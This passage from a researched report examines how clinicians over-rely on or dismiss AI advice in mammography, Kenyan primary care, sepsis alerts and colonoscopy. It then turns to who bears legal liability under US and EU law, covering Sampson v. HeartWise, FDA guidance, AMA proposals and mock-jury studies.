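Radiologists in the trial often overrode the software's highest risk ratings. They had instructions to recall women whose mammograms the software ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless it was obviously mistaken. Among the first 80,033 women, the software put 490 in this category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them (39%), of whom 136 had cancer. That early analysis could not show how many of the other 301 had cancer.

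Lång and colleagues concluded at that stage that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because radiologists recalled healthy women no more often with AI than without it. But that comparison only tests for commission errors. A radiologist who is less careful when the score is low makes omission errors, which show up as interval cancers. The later results on interval cancers are reassuring only on average.

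### What German radiologists did with the AI's prompts

The PRAIM study recorded more directly how radiologists responded to advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist chose whether to open it in a viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of the women whose mammograms were opened in that viewer by at least one radiologist.

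Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. These figures are adjusted because some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans the software had tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest, so the scans read without AI contained more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues checked their correction in several ways and got similar results, but it still protects against bias less well than random assignment would.

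The viewer also had a "safety net". The radiologist first judged the scan without help. If they cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The study therefore recorded radiologists' judgments before they saw the advice.

| Safety-net prompts in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Shown to a radiologist who had cleared the scan | 2,233 |
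| Accepted | 1,077 (48%) |
| Rejected | 1,156 (52%) |
| Accepted, and the woman was recalled | 541 |
| Accepted, and the woman had cancer | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although the other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some. Two to three years of follow-up are needed to find out how many of the women whose prompts were rejected had cancer. If few did, the radiologists were good at telling useful prompts from false alarms, but if many did, they were relying too little on the software.

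The "normal" tag raises the opposite worry. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a prompt. Much of that difference may be sensible, since scans tagged normal should be easier to read.

The study's counts allow a rough check on whether radiologists missed more cancers by reading faster, because the software also rated the control group's scans without showing anyone the result. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control scans that the software would have tagged "normal", or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or 0.13 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

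The 16 missing cancers could be due to chance, or to radiologists' choices about which scans to open with AI. Radiologists also recalled women with a "normal" tag slightly more often in the AI group, which careless reading would not produce. Still, omission errors would produce a shortfall like this one. Even if all 16 were real misses, they would be few compared with the 204 cancers that radiologists found after a prompt.

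### How a good average can hide over-reliance

A trial that compares groups measures only the net effect of AI. Suppose AI support led the MASAI radiologists to find 90 cancers they would otherwise have missed, and to miss 14 they would otherwise have found. The trial would have recorded 76 extra cancers, the same result as if AI support had led them to find 76 more and miss none.

So the trial supports using AI in a screening programme like Sweden's, but it cannot settle individual cases. If a woman was diagnosed with cancer a year after her all-clear, the trial cannot show whether the radiologist would have seen it without a low AI score. Even if the radiologist did rely too much on the score, her case would not show that AI made screening worse overall.

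Further analysis could help show whether radiologists relied too much on the AI's score. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says that the team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. The researchers are also running the software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read low-scoring scans with and without seeing the score. If radiologists missed more cancers on those scans when they could see the score, that would be evidence of over-reliance, but not proof of it in any one woman's case.

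### Warnings from a language model in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means the model found no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open, and a red pop-up requires the officer to read a warning before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and possibly surgery.

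*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

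At first, officers often ignored the warnings, and 35–40% of their visits ended with a red warning unresolved. The rate was in the same range for officers without the tool, for whom the software ran silently so that the researchers could count the warnings they would have seen. Penda's managers then coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help, and sent each officer their own rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among other officers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool than without it in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

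Officers ignored some warnings for reasons unrelated to distrust. The software was slow when many officers used it at once. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In early testing, Penda also found that officers disliked reversing a plan they had just explained to a patient. Experiments with written cases leave out these obstacles, so a clinician who would accept good advice in an experiment may not act on it at work.

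Penda's ranking rewarded officers for satisfying the software, which is useful only to the extent that the software is right. The software's ratings were informative, since reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with a green one. But reviewers also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green rating for treatment, so officers could not safely take green as proof of a sound treatment plan. These rates are approximate because two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

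The randomised trial that Ranji cites against the *JAMA* essay tested nearly the same tool in the same clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, and added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore leaves open whether the tool has a modest benefit, and it was too small to detect rare harms.

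An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified, so it must have faulted many officers who followed the advice only in part.

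The main problem with these warnings was therefore under-reliance, whereas the planted-error experiments found widespread over-reliance. The same clinicians can show both, because when 92% of warnings are appropriate, they have more chances to wrongly reject a warning than to wrongly follow one. The panel reviewed only red warnings, so its figures don't cover how officers behaved when the software should have warned them and did not.

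### Why checking weakens when errors are rare

People who check a system's output and rarely find errors stop expecting them. AHRQ calls the resulting poor monitoring "automation complacency" and notes that it is a particular risk with highly reliable systems. As software improves, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch.

In screening, the discoveries can become very rare. In the early MASAI analysis, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading only these would find a cancer about once every 100 hours.

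Expecting fewer cancers can be a sensible response to the score. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Among mammograms that scored 10, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14, so a shadow would raise the chance of cancer to about 60%. Among those that scored 1 to 7, the same shadow would raise it only to about 0.4%. A radiologist could reasonably recall a woman whose mammogram scored 10 and clear one whose mammogram scored 1 to 7. The MASAI researchers hoped the scores would have this effect, making radiologists slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to recall those at high risk.

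A radiologist who expects to find nothing may also search less and miss a shadow on the scan. The hospital's records look the same whether a quick all-clear followed a proper search or a careless one.

Experience does little to correct the habit of giving quick all-clears. When a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks. But a missed cancer may not surface for two years, and until it does, the all-clear appears to have been right.

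It is not yet clear how far vigilance falls over months of routine use. The main results of MASAI and PRAIM are averages over about 20 months, which could conceal a decline. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if studies persuade radiologists that the AI is safe, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals involved in cancer care and one medical AI developer. The drawbacks that emerged included over-reliance and less critical review of AI results. Such interviews are evidence that people working with these tools recognise the problem, but they do not measure how common it is.

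### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

A nurse who automatically dismisses sepsis alerts may have seen very few correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk-score program that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. In 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff who saw one patient at a time could not easily have discovered either figure.

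However, the share of false alarms does not alone determine how clinicians respond. Radiologists in PRAIM found cancer after only 9% of the safety-net prompts they saw, no better than the 12% of sepsis alerts that were correct, yet they accepted almost half of the prompts. The 9% may leave out some cancers in women whose prompts the radiologists rejected.

The way the prompts worked may explain this. They appeared on fewer than one scan in 100, only after the radiologist had cleared the scan, and they showed where to look again, which a sepsis alert cannot do.

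Penda also had to reduce false alarms. In early tests, the software showed red warnings whenever an officer left out parts of a patient's history that the clinics did not normally record. Acknowledging one warning could trigger another before the officer had finished typing. Penda fixed the repeated warnings and relaxed the threshold for history-taking, accepting some incomplete histories so that officers would keep reading the more serious warnings.

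### When clinicians lose the skill to check

Routine use of AI may also affect how well clinicians work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. In one randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

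In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

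The cause is less certain. Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or the later period, or to colonoscopy with or without AI. If the centres began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer to find. Staffing, workload or the season might also have changed. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

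Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to seeing growths marked on the screen and searched less actively without the marks, in which case they might recover after a few weeks of practice. The study was too short to distinguish such a habit from a lasting loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose literature search was updated in August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had become used to AI.

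The Penda study provides weak evidence for the opposite. Over the rollout, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. The warnings may have taught officers to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have taught them to write notes that avoided triggering warnings. Nobody tested the officers with the tool switched off.

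If clinicians do lose skill, they also become less able to check the AI. A radiologist who can no longer recognise a cancer will not catch one that the AI misses, however carefully they look. In the formula for the accuracy of clinician and AI together, this loss of skill lowers *r*, the chance of a right answer when the AI is wrong, even though the clinician still reviews every case.

This matters more when software replaces one of two human readers. In the early MASAI analysis, 92% of the mammograms in the AI group had scores that qualified them for a single reader. Lång and colleagues defend leaving the final decision to the radiologist partly as "a practical approach to meeting established medicolegal requirements". A hospital could keep meeting those requirements on paper long after its radiologists could no longer catch the software's mistakes.

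Doctors also have difficulty noticing their own decline, because they may find more disease with the software on than they ever did alone. Only a hospital that measures their performance without the software can discover the problem, so a hospital that never does this shares responsibility when a doctor misses the AI's error.

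## Who is legally answerable when AI-assisted care harms a patient?

When a doctor who has grown used to AI misses one of its errors, the company that made the AI may share the fault, and so may a hospital that never tested the doctor without it. A court can order any of the three to pay damages, but the patient has to prove different things against each. In the US, the claim against the doctor is usually the simplest to make.

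### What the patient has to prove

Suppose software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the bleed leaves the patient disabled. US malpractice and product-liability rules vary by state, but the patient could generally make four claims.

| Defendant | Claim | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Malpractice | A competent radiologist would have reported the bleed, and this would probably have prevented the disability | Experts may disagree about what the scan showed |
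| Hospital | Responsibility for its staff | The radiologist was negligent and worked for the hospital | Many doctors are independent contractors |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | The hospital chose, tested or staffed the system carelessly, and this caused the harm | The evidence is in the hospital's own files |
| Developer | Product liability or negligence | The software was defective, or came with poor warnings, and this caused the harm | The radiologist made the final decision |

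The mark is evidence against the radiologist, but it does not settle the malpractice claim, because the jury has to decide what a competent radiologist would have done on seeing it. In the German hospital, about one in nine marks on scans that the radiologist had called clear was right, so a competent radiologist would overrule most such marks. Overruling one without looking again is harder to defend. If a second look took five minutes and always showed whether there was a bleed, radiologists would spend about 47 minutes on second looks for each bleed they found. An expert witness could reasonably say that finding a bleed is worth that much time.

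If the software had also missed the bleed, that alone would not protect the radiologist from liability. The jury would still ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the blood. Either way, the patient has to show that an earlier report would probably have changed the outcome, which may be impossible if the bleed was already too large to treat.

A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence. If the radiologist is a contractor, the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by never testing the detector on its own patients or by allowing only one minute per scan. The patient would need the hospital's purchasing records, test results and schedules, and would have to use them to show that this carelessness led to one missed bleed.

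The claim against the developer is even harder to win. The German detector missed 20 of the 314 bleeds that were eventually found, or about 6%, while working as designed, so one miss does not prove a defect. The patient might have to show that a feasible alternative design would have caught the bleed, or that the company concealed a known weakness. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and so whether product-liability rules apply.

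Even if a patient proves that an AI tool has a weakness, its maker may not be liable. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims about devices that have passed the most demanding federal review. It generally blocks fewer claims about devices that regulators cleared because they resemble an existing product, which is how most AI devices reach the US market.

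### Why claims tend to land on the clinician

Physicians are accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides responsibility for AI-influenced care, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Brian Sheppard, a law professor who studies malpractice litigation, told the journal that software companies usually have little legal exposure in these cases. He expects the makers of AI tools to get better at protecting themselves.

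Part of the reason is that a claim against the radiologist is easier to prove. The radiologist's name is on the report, and another radiologist can look at the same scan and testify that the blood was visible. To make a case against the software company, the patient needs experts who can examine how the software was built and tested, and the company may treat that information as a trade secret. If the radiologist's insurance will cover the damages, the patient's lawyer may see little reason to sue the company as well.

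The developer of assistive software can argue that the clinician's judgement caused the harm, because the clinician makes the final decision. This is how clinicians become what Lawton and colleagues call "liability sinks". Mock-jury research suggests that jurors may also judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting correct advice from the software.

Contracts can shift the cost again through indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal costs and damages. A hospital that agrees to indemnify a vendor may have to pay for the vendor's mistakes, even if the patient wins the case against the vendor.

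### The heart-screening case in Alabama

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, which entered them into software that classed each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

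The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition. One of the clinic's doctors said nobody had interpreted the ultrasound before Sampson's death.

Sampson's widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (Justia).

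| Claim | Supreme Court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | The alleged failures were the doctors' responsibility, among other reasons |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that Sampson relied on its website |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | Nothing showed that its sign and brochures changed his decision |

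HeartWise, the developer, escaped only the negligence claim, and its licence was one of several reasons. Bettelheim (2026) therefore gives an incomplete account in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* by writing that the developer "wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors".

Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the measurements correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. The widow had accused the company of misreading tests and failing to diagnose her husband, but reading tests and diagnosing him were the doctors' tasks. She had not alleged, and no expert had testified, that the measurements or protocols were wrong or that HeartWise had designed the program negligently.

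The widow's own cardiologist blamed the clinic, saying that the program suited people in their fifties and that a 29-year-old should never have been put through it. The court also gave a reason specific to Alabama. The widow had conceded that the state's malpractice statute, which governs claims about medical care, didn't apply to HeartWise.

The licence would probably give a modern AI developer less protection. HeartWise could say that it left interpretation to the doctors, and it apparently never received the ultrasound images, whereas a bleed detector interprets the scan itself. A patient could therefore allege that the software was inaccurate, an allegation missing from the Alabama case, and call an expert to support it. The court accepted that a serious mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient, but courts in other states do not have to follow its reasoning.

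The fraud claim also shows that a company can limit its clinical role and still face a lawsuit over its advertising. HeartWise promised in a brochure that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The widow's claim depended on Sampson's mother remembering that the family had looked at the company's website before booking. One justice thought this evidence was too weak, because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. Most patients would find such a claim even harder to make, since someone who arrives in an emergency department after a fall has seen no advertising for the bleed detector.

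The Supreme Court decided which claims could continue and did not rule on whether anyone had been negligent. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The article's only medical case is the Alabama one, so it is weak evidence that the law on clinical software has changed.

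### How US device law depends on the clinician's check

Before a patient is ever harmed, regulators decide which products a company must show to be safe. In 2016, Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. According to the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, software has to meet four criteria to fall outside device regulation:

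1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

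A bleed detector fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if it clearly explains its marks. A program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results may meet all four criteria. Chatbot-style advice can therefore reach a doctor without FDA review, provided the doctor can check it.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state which patients and professionals the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The description should be in plain language and detailed enough for clinicians to judge whether the test data came from patients like their own. For each patient, the software should also report relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data.

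The guidance describes automation bias much as Skitka did and warns that urgency makes it worse, because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. FDA officials therefore do not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion.

The guidance gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it if it meets the other requirements. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. The dividing line is unclear. In the 2026 revision, the agency moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time-critical", as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.

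The FDA also does not intend to enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation, which would ordinarily fail the third criterion as too directive, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The exception seems sensible when the recommendation is right, but a clinician who gets a wrong one sees no alternatives that would prompt them to reconsider it.

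This approach is weak because the fourth criterion concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review its advice, not whether they actually do. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians trained in AI had the time and references to check ChatGPT's advice, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. The exclusion spares developers an FDA review partly because clinicians are supposed to review the advice themselves, and a clinician who is later sued cannot cite FDA clearance as a reason for having trusted the software.

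The guidance is not legally binding, and the agency is considering further rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to Covington (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how strongly a tool directs users towards an action or takes it autonomously, and by how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Such a scale would describe a clinician's actual dependence on software better than a yes-or-no test of whether review is possible.

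AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating these products. Bettelheim reports that it also opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching monitoring to risk is reasonable, but the Epic Sepsis Model's failings became known only after hospitals had installed it, so tests before sale cannot entirely replace monitoring.

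### European rules on oversight and defective software

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Developers must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

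This goes further than the US exclusion because it covers how a hospital staffs the review as well as what the software displays. But awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in evaluating chatbots. A hospital could also assign a well-trained radiologist to oversee a detector but not give them enough time to do it.

These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

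Compensation for patients comes under a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

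The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if a patient presents a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court can presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The developer may try to rebut these presumptions.

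A contract like HeartWise's would protect a developer less in Europe. Under the directive, companies cannot use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the patient. If a defective detector and a careless radiologist both missed a bleed, the patient could seek full compensation from the developer. The radiologist would remain answerable under national malpractice law. The patient would still need to establish that the detector was defective, and one that misses 6% of bleeds may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

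### Licensing boards and state laws

US state medical boards can discipline doctors for poor practice, including by revoking their licences, even if no patient sues. They treat the use of AI as part of a doctor's practice. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. It said doctors should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation and should record why if they depart from one. In the federation's view, following AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

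Boards therefore do not excuse a radiologist who accepted the software's answer without looking at the images, even if the report was correct. This standard is stricter than malpractice law, which requires that the patient was injured. It also creates extra work whichever way the doctor decides, which reduces the time the software saves.

Some states legally require clinicians to review AI output. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates according to the medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they are using it. Illinois has restricted the use of AI in therapy without licensed professionals, as AJMC notes. Therapists there may not let AI make independent treatment decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates.

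Such laws help identify who was supposed to check the advice, but they do much less to improve the check itself.

### Shielding physicians and insuring developers

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. According to Bettelheim, the AMA argues that claims should be brought against manufacturers and vendors, and possibly against health systems that require the tools, rather than against physicians as malpractice suits.

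The argument for holding developers liable is strongest when the doctor could not have found the error. The AMA gives the example of software that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check which information it used. Making the developer pay puts the cost on the company that can fix the problem for every hospital. Compulsory insurance would help patients collect damages from a small company that might otherwise go bankrupt.

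The shield's benefit to careful doctors is less clear. The developer of an assistive tool normally intends clinicians to review its advice, so a doctor who skips the review has arguably not used the tool as intended. A doctor who reviews the advice competently and is still misled has usually met the standard of care, and should win a malpractice case even without the shield. The shield might still spare that doctor the cost and distress of the case. However, if legislators defined "as intended" loosely, it would also protect doctors who had stopped checking the advice.

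Protecting physicians from liability could also leave patients with nobody to sue for negligence. If Alabama had protected Sampson's doctors because they used the screening program under its licence, and HeartWise had still escaped the negligence claim because the doctors made the decisions, his widow would have had only the fraud claim. To avoid this, legislators would have to make developers liable in the same law that protects physicians. Insurance alone would not be enough, because an insurer pays only if the company it insures is liable.

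In June 2026, AMA delegates resolved that AI should remain an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. It seems inconsistent for the association to ask that physicians control decisions but not be liable for them. The two positions are compatible only if physicians remain liable for errors that a proper review would have caught, and others pay for the rest.

### Liability for hospitals that require a tool

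The AMA also wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when they require clinicians to use a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error. When a hospital requires a radiologist to use an AI detector, the hospital, rather than the radiologist, has chosen to take the risk. The hospital can also negotiate with the vendor, test the product on local patients, and stop using it if it performs badly.

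Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally prefer to make developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, because many systems are opaque, which makes their flaws hard to identify. A hospital can rarely discover why an algorithm errs, but it can count the errors without knowing the cause, as the Danish hospital's test of its bleed detector shows.

A rule that applied only to mandatory tools would also be easy to avoid. A hospital could call the software optional while assigning radiologists more scans than they could read without it. Courts would have to consider whether clinicians could realistically refuse to use it, which is harder to prove than a written requirement.

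### Dividing the damages

About two weeks before its November call, the AMA published a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also opposes clauses that make others pay for a vendor's errors (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Supporters of shared liability often cite aviation, where investigators and courts may divide fault among the pilots, the systems and the manufacturers when automation fails. Johns Hopkins Carey Business School suggests that healthcare could benefit from similar reform, according to AJMC.

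Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer ($500,000), 30% to the hospital ($300,000) and 20% to the radiologist ($200,000). If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would pay $800,000, and the developer would have little financial reason to improve the product. How the law treats indemnification clauses may therefore matter as much as how fault is divided.

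If each defendant owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient receives only $500,000. If the law instead lets the patient collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, the hospital or the radiologist may have to cover the developer's half. Shared liability can still leave the clinician paying for the software's errors unless developers carry insurance.

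Dividing fault also requires evidence about each party's conduct. The jury would need to know what the software displayed, how accurate it was for patients like this one, how much time the hospital allowed, and what the radiologist did. Gathering this evidence would make cases slower and more expensive than a malpractice claim against one doctor, but it would bring out facts about the hospital and developer that such a claim might not.

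### Licensing autonomous AI

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in 2026 that autonomous clinical AI be licensed. Licensing would suit software that makes decisions without a clinician's review, because there would be no reviewing clinician to blame. A licensing body could limit the software to tasks it had proved competent at, and restrict or withdraw its licence if its performance declined. It could also make insurance a condition of the licence, so that an injured patient had someone to claim against.

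*Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the AMA's policy against allowing AI to hold a physician's licence. In November 2026, AMA leaders also distinguished between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine itself. There is good reason for caution, because a licence works partly through a doctor's fear of losing it. Software has no such fear, so any penalty would have to fall on the company that runs it. A licence also assumes that its holder will be the same person next week, but a company can replace its model overnight. The licensing body would have to decide when an updated model needed a new examination.

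Those are reasons to license the company together with a particular version of its software, and to test the software repeatedly, rather than to have no licence. Clinicians face a greater risk if a hospital runs software as if it were autonomous but still has a doctor sign the output. The doctor would then be liable for decisions that nobody expected them to review.

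## Whom do jurors and patients blame?

If a US malpractice case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. Most claims settle before then, but the lawyers negotiate based on how they expect a jury would decide, so jurors' opinions affect settlements too. Because few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a jury, researchers have asked members of the public to read short accounts of imaginary cases and judge the doctor.

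### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults, who each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was being sued by the patient or family. Participants then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

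The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. Some read nothing about it, some read that an AI system had missed the abnormality too, and some read that the AI had found it. Two more groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five groups.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
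|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but a larger share sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the abnormality than when there was no AI. The difference was about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and about 14 in the cancer case. Bernstein calls this the "AI penalty". When the AI had also made the mistake, the radiologist was not clearly protected, since the differences of six points and two points could easily be chance.

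Telling participants the error rates helped the radiologist much more in the bleed case than in the cancer case. Learning that half of the AI's flags were false alarms cut support for the plaintiff by 24 points in the bleed case, which removed the penalty. In the cancer case it cut support by less than six points, which could be due to chance with only about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity. A defence lawyer could reasonably present the error rate, but could not count on it to reduce support for the plaintiff.

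Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That fits the false-alarm rate, but it fits the other figure less well, because an AI that is wrong in only 1% of all-clears sounds excellent. Those participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such good software also missed it.

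The error rates in the experiment were realistic, since both lie between those of the German and Danish bleed detectors. But a product's overall false-alarm rate understates how often it is wrong when a radiologist disagrees with it. When the German detector marked a bleed and the radiologist disagreed, the detector was wrong about eight times in nine. That figure would help the defence more, and it is more relevant because the lawsuit is about a disagreement.

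### Reading the scan twice

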